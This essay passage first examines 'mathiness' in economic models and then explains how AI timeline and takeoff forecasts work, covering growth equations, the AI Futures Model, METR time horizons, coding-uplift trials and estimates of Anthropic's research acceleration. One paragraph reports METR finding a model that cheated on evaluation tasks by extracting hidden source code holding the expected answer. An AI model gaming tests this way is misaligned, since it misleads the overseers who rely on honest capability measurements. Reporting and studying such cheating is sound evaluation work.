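Pfleiderer was more consistent. He compares theorists who pick assumptions to get a desired result with researchers who pick their data, but says he is concerned with how people use models, not with their builders' incentives. Theorists may do this unknowingly, and working backwards from a conclusion can be valuable. Franco Modigliani and Merton Miller, for example, identified what would have to be true for a firm's mix of debt and shares to make no difference, which also showed other economists what might make it matter.

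Readers can apply the auditing rule against rhetorical use without guessing at the author's purpose, even though rhetoric has one. Saltelli and colleagues quote an old warning that most simulation models have so many parameters that "judicious fiddling" can produce almost any behaviour while the values stay plausible. If other plausible values would have reversed the conclusion, the author's choice of values decided it, and readers need to know that even if the author chose in good faith.

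### Faults that resemble mathiness

The Dutch leukaemia figure helps distinguish mathiness from false precision. A range of 0.4 to 0.5 cases is falsely precise if the real uncertainty is much wider, even if everyone remembers that the calculation assumes power lines cause leukaemia. Announcing that power lines cause some extra cases every year, without stating that assumption, is mathiness, however wide the range.

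Plain error is also different from mathiness. Modellers assessing the safety of Yucca Mountain, a planned American store for nuclear waste, assumed that water percolated down through the rock at no more than 1 millimetre a year. *Should statistics rescue mathematical modelling* (Saltelli, 2017) recounts that scientists then found a chlorine isotope from nuclear bomb tests at the site, which implied a speed of about 3,000 millimetres a year. The modellers were badly wrong, but their error could be discovered because the percolation rate had a unit and an agreed meaning.

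A forecast can also be bad without being mathy. During the Second World War, Arrow worked as a weather officer in a group whose month-ahead forecasts did no better than chance. When the forecasters asked to stop, they were told that the commanding general knew the forecasts were no good but needed them "for planning purposes".

Needless difficulty is the hardest fault to separate from mathiness, because Lipton and Steinhardt include it in the term. They complain of papers that use mathematics "to bulldoze rather than to clarify". Under Romer's definition, which the five tests follow, a paper full of unnecessary equations is tiresome but isn't mathiness, provided the equations are accurate and the words match them. Difficulty still makes each test slower to apply, and a reader who gives up halfway cannot say that the paper passed.

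These differences support the complaint that mathiness has no accepted definition. Conversable Economist describes it as hiding predetermined conclusions behind a model that looks objective, which is closer to DeLong's account than to Romer's. Romer conceded that he could be more precise. So people can agree that the word is damning and still disagree about who deserves it, as Romer and DeLong did in the dispute between Piketty and Zucman and their critics, Krusell and Smith.

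The tests break that dispute into smaller questions. Piketty and Zucman said nothing about gross saving, which was a failure of disclosure. Krusell and Smith's depreciation rate had a clear meaning, so DeLong could compare it with the data. If he was right that it was too high, they had made an ordinary mistake.

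## How AI timeline and takeoff models work

In the AI models that borrow from growth theory, the software level, S, replaces the economist's A. It is how much AI capability a unit of computing yields, as a multiple of a base year. If S doubles, a lab can match its old results with half the chips. Research input, R, could be the number of researchers at work. The central equation is:

growth rate of S = c × R^L × S^(−B)

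Here c is a constant and L measures the returns to research input. If L is 0.5, a lab needs four times as many researchers to double the growth rate, because people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. B measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If B is 0.4, then once S has doubled, the same number of researchers improve it about 24 per cent more slowly.

The equation comes from Romer and from Charles Jones. In Romer's 1990 paper, the stock of ideas grows at a rate proportional to the number of researchers, which means L is 1 and B is 0. Jones objected in 1995 that rich countries employed far more researchers than they used to, yet grew no faster. His version allows L to be below 1 and B to be above 0. A fixed number of researchers then produces less growth each year, and steady growth requires a steadily rising number. In the long run, each doubling of research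 input produces L/B doublings of S. Forecasters often call this ratio r, the returns to software research.

### When AI does the research

In Jones's theory, the extra researchers come from a growing population. AI could supply them much faster. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a mathematical study from the research organisation Forethought, shows how forecasters make the substitution. Suppose AI can do all the research, and a lab runs it on a fixed number of chips. Each doubling of S lets the lab run twice as many AI researchers, so R rises in step with S and the equation becomes:

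growth rate of S = c × S^(L−B)

If L is greater than B, r is above 1 and every improvement speeds up the next. For example, if L is 0.6 and B is 0.4, r is 1.5 and each doubling of S takes about 13 per cent less time than the one before. After ten doublings, the next takes a quarter as long as the first. If the first takes a year, the infinite series of doublings finishes in less than eight years. If B is 0.9, r is about 0.67. AI keeps improving, but each doubling takes 23 per cent longer than the last, and after ten doublings the next takes eight times as long as the first. When r is exactly 1, S grows exponentially.

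Romer's original values would give much faster acceleration, because each doubling would take half as long as the last. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described this case in 1985. If the first doubling of computing speed took two years and made digital researchers work twice as fast, the second would take one year and the third six months, and speed would become infinite after four years.

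Forecasters don't expect that to happen. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* treats the infinity as a sign that something missing from the equation, such as a physical limit, must take over first. It also argues that the equation makes runaway growth look easier than it is, because the equation describes continuous improvement, while a lab has to train a new model before that model can help build the next. If each round of improvement takes at least three months, for example, at most four rounds fit into a year. S then cannot become infinite by any fixed date, however large each step is, though it could still grow faster than any exponential.

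Papers define r differently. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* defines it as 1 + L − B, which passes 1 at the same point as L/B but is otherwise a different number. In the first example above, r would be 1.2 instead of 1.5. The paper also points out that S measures efficiency in models like these. Doubling S gives a lab twice as many AI researchers of the same ability, so the result is "a labour explosion".

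Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion*, compared the speed of software progress with the growth in research effort behind it, and concluded that r is probably above 1. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, simulated the resulting loop with the supply of chips held constant. In their model, research needs labour to design new algorithms and chips to test them, so a lab with a thousand times more AI researchers but the same number of chips would get less than a thousand times more research done.

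### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) handles this bottleneck in more detail. The group is best known for AI 2027, a scenario it published in April 2025, and it built the model to forecast both when AI will take over AI research and what happens afterwards. The inputs are projections of the leading lab's computing power and staff, results from tests of existing AI systems, and a long list of parameters. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) counts 33 of them and offers a version with eight. (METR is a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do.)

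The model's main output is the path over time of the AI research progress multiplier, which is how many times faster AI research advances with AI help than without it. The model also gives dates for a series of milestones.

| Milestone | What the AI can do |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder | A lab would sooner lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software work |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | Automate AI research completely, making human researchers obsolete |
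| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | Match or beat top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Artificial superintelligence | Surpass the best humans by twice the gap between them and the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks |

The model uses the same equations throughout a run, which the first two milestones divide into three stages. The modellers say their translation from research ability to the general abilities in the last two rows is very rough.

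**Automating coding.** The model tracks capability by effective compute, E, which is the computation used to train a model multiplied by the software level:

E = C × S

The December 2025 version uses METR's time horizons to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs. An AI's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long they take skilled people. The modellers extend the past relationship between horizon and effective compute, usually along a curve on which each doubling of the horizon is easier than the last. They then guess what horizon an Automated Coder would have.

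That guess is hard to make precisely. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the modellers, wondered whether a horizon of one month would be enough or whether it would have to be a hundred years. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), he later cut his central value from three years to one because a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, impressed him.

Before the milestone arrives, AI already does part of the coding. The share of tasks it can do follows an S-shaped curve as E grows. For each task, let G be the labour available, human and AI together. Total coding labour is:

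H = (average of G^(−2) over all tasks)^(−1/2)

This formula gives most weight to the tasks with the least labour. If AI can do unlimited amounts of half the tasks for free, and the human coders move to the other half, coding labour rises only 2.8-fold. If AI does 90 per cent of the tasks, it rises about 32-fold. The model then takes the square root of these increases, because coders working in parallel get in each other's way. This reduces them to 1.7-fold and 5.6-fold.

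Coding speeds up research only by letting researchers run more experiments, and experiments also need chips. The number of experiments a lab gets through, X, is:

X = (a × k^ρ + (1 − a) × h^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here h is the square root of coding labour, and k is the computing power set aside for experiments, raised to the power 0.65, so using ten times as many chips multiplies k by about 4.5. The weight a lies between 0 and 1. The modellers' central value for ρ is about −0.155. Because ρ is negative, neither input can fully replace the other, and even unlimited coding labour would speed up research by only a finite multiple. The modellers gave a 90 per cent range of 2 to 201 for that multiple. At the low end chips are a severe bottleneck, while at the high end they hardly matter for a long time.

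**Automating research taste.** A lab also has to choose which experiments to run and work out what the results mean. The model calls skill at this research taste, T. A median researcher at the lab has a taste of 1, and one who is better than 99.9 per cent of colleagues has a taste of 3.7, so the same number of experiments gets that researcher 3.7 times as far. Research input is:

R = T × X

AI moves up this scale by the same number of standard deviations each time effective compute doubles. It replaces the humans it has overtaken, and T is the average for whoever is left. The average rises slowly while AI is replacing the weakest researchers, then quickly once everyone relies on the AI's judgement. The stage ends when AI matches the lab's best researcher.

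An AI three times as far above the median as the top human would have a taste of 3.7³, or about 51, before the model applies an upper limit. People do not vary that much, so the scale above the top human is extrapolation.

**The feedback loop.** Research input then goes into the borrowed equation:

growth rate of S = c × R × S^(−B)

L no longer appears because the model puts diminishing returns into X instead. The rise in S increases effective compute. This improves AI's coding and taste, which raises R again. The loop operates from the beginning, but in the third stage it no longer includes humans, who would slow it down.

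By then, further improvements in coding matter less and less, because the lab is short of chips for experiments. So the modellers ask what would happen if only taste improved. Let m be the number of times taste doubles when S doubles. R then rises as S^m, and the growth rate of S is proportional to S^(m−B). Growth therefore speeds up if m/B is above 1, which is the earlier threshold with m in place of L.

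Eli Lifland, another of the modellers, used central values of about 0.248 for m and 0.315 for B. This makes m/B 0.79, and each doubling of research speed takes about 20 per cent longer than the last. Taste alone would not produce runaway growth in his central case, but the parameters are so uncertain that it did in 38 per cent of his simulations. The model also allows the supply of chips to grow, so AI can pass the later milestones even when m/B is below 1. Some simulations go from a Superhuman AI Researcher to superintelligence in months. In others, the acceleration fades and progress has to wait for more computing power.

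Davidson and Houlden estimated r mostly from how much less computing AI needs each year to reach the same performance. The AI Futures Project prefers research taste because it expects better judgement to drive any intelligence explosion more than having more AI workers would. If this is right, a model that counts workers leaves out the main driver. But using research taste replaces a trend in efficiency with an estimate of how fast AI improves at a skill that few people have tried to measure.

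### From parameters to a distribution of dates

The full model is too large to work by hand, but *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) offers a small one that gives similar results. It forecasts when the Automated Coder will arrive based on coding uplift, which is how many times faster engineers work with AI than without it. It assumes that uplift minus 1 doubles at regular intervals.

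In August 2026, Kokotajlo's central estimates were that uplift was 2, that uplift minus 1 doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive around May 2028.

Other values are plausible. If engineers were working only 1.2 times as fast, as one METR study suggested, the date would be about a year later. If uplift minus 1 doubled every three and a half months, the date would be about six months earlier than Kokotajlo's.

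A Monte Carlo simulation handles this by giving each parameter a range of values, some more probable than others. A computer draws one value for each parameter, calculates the date, and repeats the process many times. If the Automated Coder arrives by the end of 2027 in 30 per cent of the runs, the forecast probability of its arrival by then is 30 per cent. The median is the date by which it has arrived in half the runs. The AI Futures Model works in the same way, except that each run is a full simulated history that can continue past 2050.

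The modellers choose the ranges and which parameters should move together. For example, they assumed that if AI gets better at coding unusually fast, it probably gets better at research taste unusually fast too. As a result, runs with early arrival tend to have rapid takeoff. In Lifland's December 2025 runs, the taste-only loop was at least as fast as the one in the AI 2027 forecast in 17 per cent of all runs, and in about 35 per cent of those where AI coding reached a superhuman level in 2027.

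The resulting distribution covers uncertainty about the parameters but not the possibility that the equations are wrong, so the modellers adjust the results afterwards. In December, Lifland got a median of late 2030 for the Automated Coder from the model and moved it to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes and possible shortages of training data. But he forecast a faster takeoff than the model did, raising the chance of superintelligence within three years of the Automated Coder from 43 per cent to 60 per cent, because the equations leave out AI's ability to speed up chip production. These adjustments seem reasonable, but they mean that the published forecast combines the model's output with Lifland's opinion of the model.

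In the August revision, the group stopped relying on time horizons alone and now sets the effective compute an Automated Coder needs in three ways, using coding uplift, time horizon, and the revenue of the leading AI company. Each modeller chooses how much weight to give each method. The three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as some reason for confidence. The group acknowledged that it might have been "subconsciously biased" when choosing the parameters, and said that Lifland had seen results from the simple uplift model before setting his own parameters. The agreement is still some evidence for the dates, but weaker than if three separate teams had reached them.

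The revision also simulates training runs explicitly, so labs in the model must now train a new AI before they benefit from a software improvement. This makes very fast takeoffs less likely, for much the same reason as in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. The group also clarified that its forecasts assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no government or company deliberately slowing it down.

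The latest forecasts are much earlier than those of a year before. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive in 2027. Their estimates of the chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 range from 35 to 65 per cent. Their main reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress at about twice the historical rate, mostly because of AI. They calculated that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7.

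To produce these dates, the modellers kept the existing model and its parameter ranges, and threw away every run that failed to match a multiplier of 1.7 in November 2026. In the remaining runs, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. When they also required a multiplier of 1.2 in May, the median date moved later, because AI's contribution grew more slowly in the runs that were left.

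Filtering is a sensible way to use new evidence, but here the February date depends on an unlikely part of the original distribution. Even Kokotajlo's parameters, the most aggressive in the group, had given less than a 4 per cent chance of a multiplier of at least 1.7. The date also depends on an estimate that METR itself regards as uncertain. METR would not have been surprised if Anthropic's overall speed-up were anywhere from 1.3 to 3. The group extended several trends separately as well, so it did not rely on this one result. Most of those trends pointed to the second half of 2027 or to mid-2028.

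### Earlier models

Hans Moravec, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg made some of the first forecasts of this kind by estimating how many operations the human brain performs per second and when computers would match it. In her 2020 report on biological anchors, Ajeya Cotra instead estimated how much computation it would take to train a system like the human brain, and when developers would have that much. She counted better algorithms as extra computation, which is the idea behind effective compute.

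As a made-up example, suppose the target is 10,000 times the effective compute of today's largest training run. If training computation grows fourfold each year and the software level threefold, effective compute grows twelvefold a year, and developers reach the target in just under four years. Without software progress, they would need more than six and a half years.

Cotra's median date for transformative AI, which she defined as AI with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution, was 2050. The AI Futures Project uses the same method but sets the target from tests of AI systems, which it considers better evidence than a comparison with the brain. It still thinks forecasts based on the brain have a surprisingly good record. Legg has given a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028 since about 2001, and Kurzweil has predicted it for 2029 since 1999. Moravec's record is weaker, since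 in 1988 he expected supercomputers to reach human level by 2010.

Cotra's report did not model AI speeding up its own development. Tom Davidson added that in his 2023 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*. The research institute Epoch AI wrote the code and ran the simulations. *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, also by Epoch AI, lets readers enter their own parameters.

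Davidson took his target from Cotra's method, then divided AI research into many tasks. He asked how much more effective compute AI needs to do all of them than to do the first 20 per cent. If the gap is small, AI quickly goes from a useful assistant to a full replacement. According to the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, the core of the model is three production functions, for hardware research, software research, and goods and services. Each combines capital, labour and effective compute, so the model covers the whole economy. An equation like Jones's then turns research input into software progress.

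With Davidson's settings, the model's date for AI that can do almost everything was 2040. Computation and algorithms both improved faster than he assumed, and using the newer figures moves that date to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

Epoch's *GATE* (2025) also uses Jones's approach for hardware and software research, but develops the economic side further by linking automation to investment and economic growth. It includes adjustment costs, which make it expensive to expand production too quickly. For example, a company that wants ten times as many chips next year would have to pay more than this year's price, because chipmakers would need to build new factories. With median parameters, the model's date for AI that can do almost everything is 2034.

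The AI 2027 timelines forecast, published in April 2025, used two methods to predict when AI would reach a milestone called the superhuman coder. A superhuman coder is an AI as productive as a lab would be with 30 times as many programmers, all as good as its best one and working 30 times faster. The first method, time horizon extension, continued METR's trend until the horizon was long enough for a superhuman coder. The second, benchmarks and gaps, estimated when AI would reach the top score on a set of research engineering tasks, then added time for each remaining gap between doing well on a test and doing the actual job.

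Both methods then shortened the remaining time to allow for AI's help with research. If a step would take human researchers two years and the average multiplier during it is 2, the step takes one year. The AI Futures Project later realised that this calculation left out diminishing returns. A multiplier of 2 would have permanently doubled the growth of software, no matter how many of the easy ideas labs had already used up. This amounts to setting B to 0 in the borrowed equation, as Romer did in 1990, and the new model made the same correction that Jones had.

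A separate AI 2027 takeoff forecast did include diminishing returns. It used two values of r, 2.77 and 1.56, which mean that each doubling of research speed takes 64 or 78 per cent as long as the one before.

### What the modellers want from their models

The AI Futures Project found surveys of experts an unsatisfactory way to forecast AI. In a 2023 survey, academics gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of all occupations, though the two questions are closely related. Another simple method is to extend a single trend. Annual revenue at the leading AI companies was about $20 billion in late 2025 and growing roughly fourfold a year, which would take it to $100 trillion, most of the world economy, by the end of 2031. But forecasters can't use this calculation to work out what would happen if the supply of chips started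 growing more slowly.

The group says a detailed model is useful mainly because it makes explicit the reasoning that would otherwise stay in somebody's head. Readers can see which assumptions matter and try their own values on the group's website. The model also helps the modellers decide which arguments deserve more attention. They simulated training runs partly to estimate how a policy that limits computing power would change the forecast.

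They base only some of the parameter values on data and describe the rest as "intuitive guesses". In December 2025, Kokotajlo called this the best existing model of an intelligence explosion, but said he didn't trust it very much for timelines and trusted it even less for takeoff. He thought people should turn to a model like this only after deciding, on simpler grounds, that human-level AI within a decade was a serious possibility.

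Other modellers are similarly cautious. Davidson and Houlden warn that guesswork and subjective judgement significantly influence their results. *GATE* is a tool for exploring many assumptions about AI and the economy. According to the AI Futures Project, neither *GATE* nor Davidson claimed that their models were meant to describe progress well after AI research is fully automated.

The AI 2027 scenario tells one detailed story, with two endings, while the forecasts published with it give ranges of dates. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland recalled giving a probability of perhaps 10 or 20 per cent to the goal that the AI develops in the story. He said any specific goal would be unlikely, because nobody can predict such a thing exactly.

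## Can the variables be measured?

Most variables in the AI models are easier to measure than McGrattan and Prescott's "location". The chips in a training run perform a definite number of operations, whether or not their owner publishes it. Other variables refer to something real that people can measure only roughly, and a milestone such as the Automated Coder may be impossible to observe until a lab has passed it. A roughly measured variable is still meaningful, but estimates of it need wide margins of error.

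| Variable | Unit | Instrument | Recent reading | Independent of the forecasting model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training computation | Operations | Chips, their speed and the length of the run | Usually secret | Yes |
| Software level | Multiple of a base year | Computation needed to reach a fixed score | Grows perhaps 2- to 5-fold a year | Partly |
| Time horizon | Hours of skilled human work | Timed tasks and a fitted curve | About a working week, with a large error | Yes |
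| Share of research tasks automated | Per cent | None agreed | A guess of 25 to 50 in January 2026 | No |
| Coding uplift | Ratio of speeds | Randomised trials, staff surveys | 1.04 to 1.2 in a trial, 4 in a survey | Yes |
| AI research progress multiplier | Ratio of speeds | Recent progress compared with the earlier trend | About 1.7, very uncertain | Mostly |
| Research taste | Median researcher = 1 | None yet | None | No |
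| Automated Coder | Reached or not | A lab's choice | Nobody has observed the choice | Only after the event |

### Computation and the software level

Training computation can be measured as the product of the number of chips, the operations each can perform per second, the fraction of that capacity in use, and the length of the run. For example, 100,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, running at 40 per cent of capacity for 100 days, perform about 3.5 × 10²⁶ operations. Someone has to decide whether to count failed runs and the computation used to generate training data, but statisticians face similar decisions about which buildings count as capital.

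Secrecy is the bigger obstacle, because labs know their own figures but seldom publish them. Outsiders have to work from whatever a company reveals about its chips. METR's simplified timelines model assumes that computing power grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, which its author, Thomas Kwa, says is consistent with Epoch AI's estimates.

Researchers measure the software level, S, indirectly. They pick a test score and compare how much training computation older and newer systems needed to reach it. If one system needed 9 × 10²⁴ operations and another, a year later, needs 3 × 10²⁴ for the same score, S has tripled. Like the economist's A, S is a residual, so it includes the effect of anything the researchers did not count, such as better training data or training on problems that resemble the test.

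Estimates of how fast the software level S grows differ widely. In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues, working with Epoch AI, studied language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the computation needed for a given performance halved about every 8 months, with a 95 per cent interval of 5 to 14 months. At that rate S would grow about 2.8-fold a year, with a range of 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold. Kwa's model starts from 5-fold growth a year, and he calls his parameter values educated guesses. Over five years, 2.8-fold annual growth multiplies S by about 180, and 5-fold growth multiplies it by about 3,100.

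A more basic problem is that S depends on the size of the training run, yet the formula for effective compute, C × S, treats it as a single number. Earlier estimates implied that algorithms had become 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues used experiments on small models and a survey of other work, and could at first account for a gain of less than 100-fold. They then found that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, has an advantage over its predecessor that grows with the size of the training run. Allowing for this, they could explain a gain of about 6,900-fold.

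Forecasters often track effective compute through an index that merges many test scores, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index. An index can rank AI systems reliably without measuring how many times better one is than another. To convert points into computation, forecasters must also assume how much computation each point takes, and that amount may change along the scale.

### Time horizons

Time horizon has the best-documented instrument of any capability variable. METR introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). Skilled people attempt each task first, and METR usually takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length. It then runs an AI on the same tasks and fits a logistic curve for the chance of success on a task of length t, which can be written as:

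p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here h is the 50 per cent time horizon, and k sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 10 hours and k is 1, the AI succeeds on half of 10-hour tasks and 80 per cent of 2.5-hour tasks.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the version of the measure in use until this autumn. The tasks came mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer could score them. METR ran each AI six times on every task. The people it timed had about five years' experience on average but were new to the task, as a freelance contractor would be, so an eight-hour horizon does not mean an AI can do an established employee's day of work. An AI's successes also cluster by task. On tasks close to its own horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another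 third.

By the spring, the tasks were becoming too short to measure AI systems reliably. METR labelled readings above 16 hours unreliable, and The Decoder reported that only five of the 228 tasks were that long. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected cheating more often than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the AI extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. When METR counted cheating as failure, the horizon was 11.3 hours, with a 95 per cent interval of 5 to 40. Excluding those attempts gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400, and counting them as successes gave more than 270. METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement.

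*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) presented METR's replacement set in November, which includes much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

The critics disagree less about the trend than about what a given horizon means. METR (2026) said in March that the choice of tasks often makes a horizon uncertain by a factor of two in either direction. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the data to allow for errors in the estimates of how long the tasks take people. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would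 change them by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every case. At the current pace, a 2.3-fold error in every horizon would shift the date for reaching a given horizon by only about four months.

ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR timed stronger people on the harder tasks. If so, long tasks would look shorter than they are, and the doubling time could also change.

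Fithian (2026) raises a more serious objection in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. Using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, he dropped the assumption that difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, and found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes but rises almost linearly elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A forecaster who treats every doubling as equal will misread the trend between 2 and 30 minutes.

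Time horizon is still measurable, because other people can repeat the procedure and argue about its error without relying on a forecasting model. Its link to automation is much weaker. Lifland and colleagues said in August that it was unclear whether any finite horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder.

### How much of the research AI does

Kwa guesses that AI could automate between 25 and 50 per cent of AI research tasks in January 2026. In his model, automating a share f of tasks speeds up human work by a factor of 1/(1 − f), so those shares correspond to speed-ups of 1.33 and 2. One way he suggests to estimate f is to ask lab employees how much faster they work and solve the formula for f. A share estimated this way cannot also be evidence that the formula is right.

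An independent measurement would start from a list of tasks, and the result would depend on how they were weighted. Suppose a project has nine tasks of one hour each and one of eleven hours, and AI does the nine short ones instantly. AI has automated 90 per cent of the tasks but only 45 per cent of the time. The project now takes 11 hours instead of 20, so the true speed-up is 1.8. The formula gives this result from the share of time, but gives 10 from the share of tasks.

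Indicators also differ in how early they register automation. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, and said this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a stricter test, in which Epoch AI tried six AI systems on its own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of employees, including the two that lead its capabilities index. Counting code shows a large change early, whereas testing whole pieces of work may show almost nothing until AI is close to replacing someone.

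Anthropic has also shared a graph of how the percentages of its research tasks at various levels of automation have changed over time, and Lifland and colleagues used it in their November forecast. This is better than guessing f, but outsiders would need to know how Anthropic divided its research into tasks before they could put those percentages into Kwa's formula.

### How much faster AI makes people work

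Coding uplift is easier to define, because researchers can give some people AI, withhold it from others, and time them. METR ran such a trial in early 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers and 246 tasks from projects they knew well. For each task, METR randomly allowed or barred AI. The developers took 19 per cent longer when AI was allowed, but afterwards they believed it had made them about 20 per cent faster.

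A follow-up published in February 2026 found that developers worked between 1.04 and 1.2 times as fast with AI. As Lifland and colleagues note, METR thought these figures were too low because people who expected AI to be useful were less likely to take part. The problem will get worse as AI improves. If AI made developers 20 times as fast, few would volunteer for a study that might have them spend four working weeks on what they could finish in a day with AI.

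METR's latest design avoids the problem by giving everyone AI. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to speed up a script that trains an AI model. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8. This compares one AI with another, so it does not measure the total effect of AI. Multiplying the 1.8 by an earlier estimate for Opus 4.6 would give a total, but only if both gains apply to the same kind of work.

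Staff surveys give much higher figures. Anthropic employees' estimates of their coding uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. It criticised the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions, and cited its own research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers. Developers in the 2025 trial were wrong even about whether AI helped.

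The AI Futures Project accepts that the employees are probably biased, but argues that it can still estimate the growth rate from their answers unless the bias has grown. Whether that is true depends on the kind of bias. The group extrapolates uplift minus 1, which rose from 0.25 to 3, so it doubled about every two months. If employees always overstate uplift minus 1 by the same proportion, the doubling time is unaffected. But if they always overstate their total speed by 20 per cent, the true uplift rose from 1.04 to 3.33, and uplift minus 1 doubled about every five weeks. A small constant error changes the result a lot because the first uplift figure was so close to 1. Kokotajlo's estimate of five months is more cautious than either, since he gave weight to colleagues who thought growth was slower.

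### How much faster a whole laboratory moves

The AI research progress multiplier applies to all of a lab's research, not only its coding. Measuring it directly would require an otherwise identical lab without AI, so in practice researchers compare recent progress with that of earlier years.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most thorough attempt so far. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the design. Over eleven weeks, METR staff held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing, headcount and AI use. Their main indicator was Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. They estimated that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates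 from 1.1 to 2.9.

Including AI systems from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been understated, or that Anthropic's systems might be less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' systems.

METR then guessed that about 80 per cent of the acceleration was due to AI. Taking 80 per cent of the extra 0.9 implies that AI alone has multiplied the rate of progress by about 1.7, the figure the AI Futures Project used in November. If the total acceleration were 1.4 times instead of 1.9, the same calculation would give only 1.3. The calculation also treats a point on the index as the same amount of progress anywhere on the scale, and the index leans towards tasks with clear goals and checkable answers.

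Outsiders can't repeat most of the analysis, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, the redactions cover METR's specific evidence that growth in training computation does not explain Anthropic's acceleration. A reader needs that evidence to conclude that AI is causing the acceleration.

The error matters because Anthropic's safety rules set a threshold at twice the fastest sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much, provided the acceleration is plausibly attributable to AI (Cotra 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). In August, Anthropic published a document saying that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version gave a central estimate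 just below 2 and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated that one of its leading indicators implied 1.97. In November, Cotra concluded that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold already, while Anthropic's securities filing said the company "may imminently meet" it.

The interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so nobody can say with confidence whether the figure is above or below 2. But people can disagree in this way only about a term that refers to something, and nobody found a referent for "location". The measurement can also contradict a forecast. METR made its estimate without using the AI Futures Model, which had assigned very little probability to a multiplier as high as 1.7. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

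### Research taste

Research taste has a clear scale, which is how far researchers get with the same number of experiments. A study could measure it by adapting METR's fixed-task design, giving every participant the same coding help and chips and varying only who chooses the experiments. The study would be expensive, because judging a research direction may take months and luck would obscure the differences between individuals.

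Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes early work in METR's November update. METR asked AI systems to design new tests of AI, and its own researchers judged none of the designs useful. The AI systems also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

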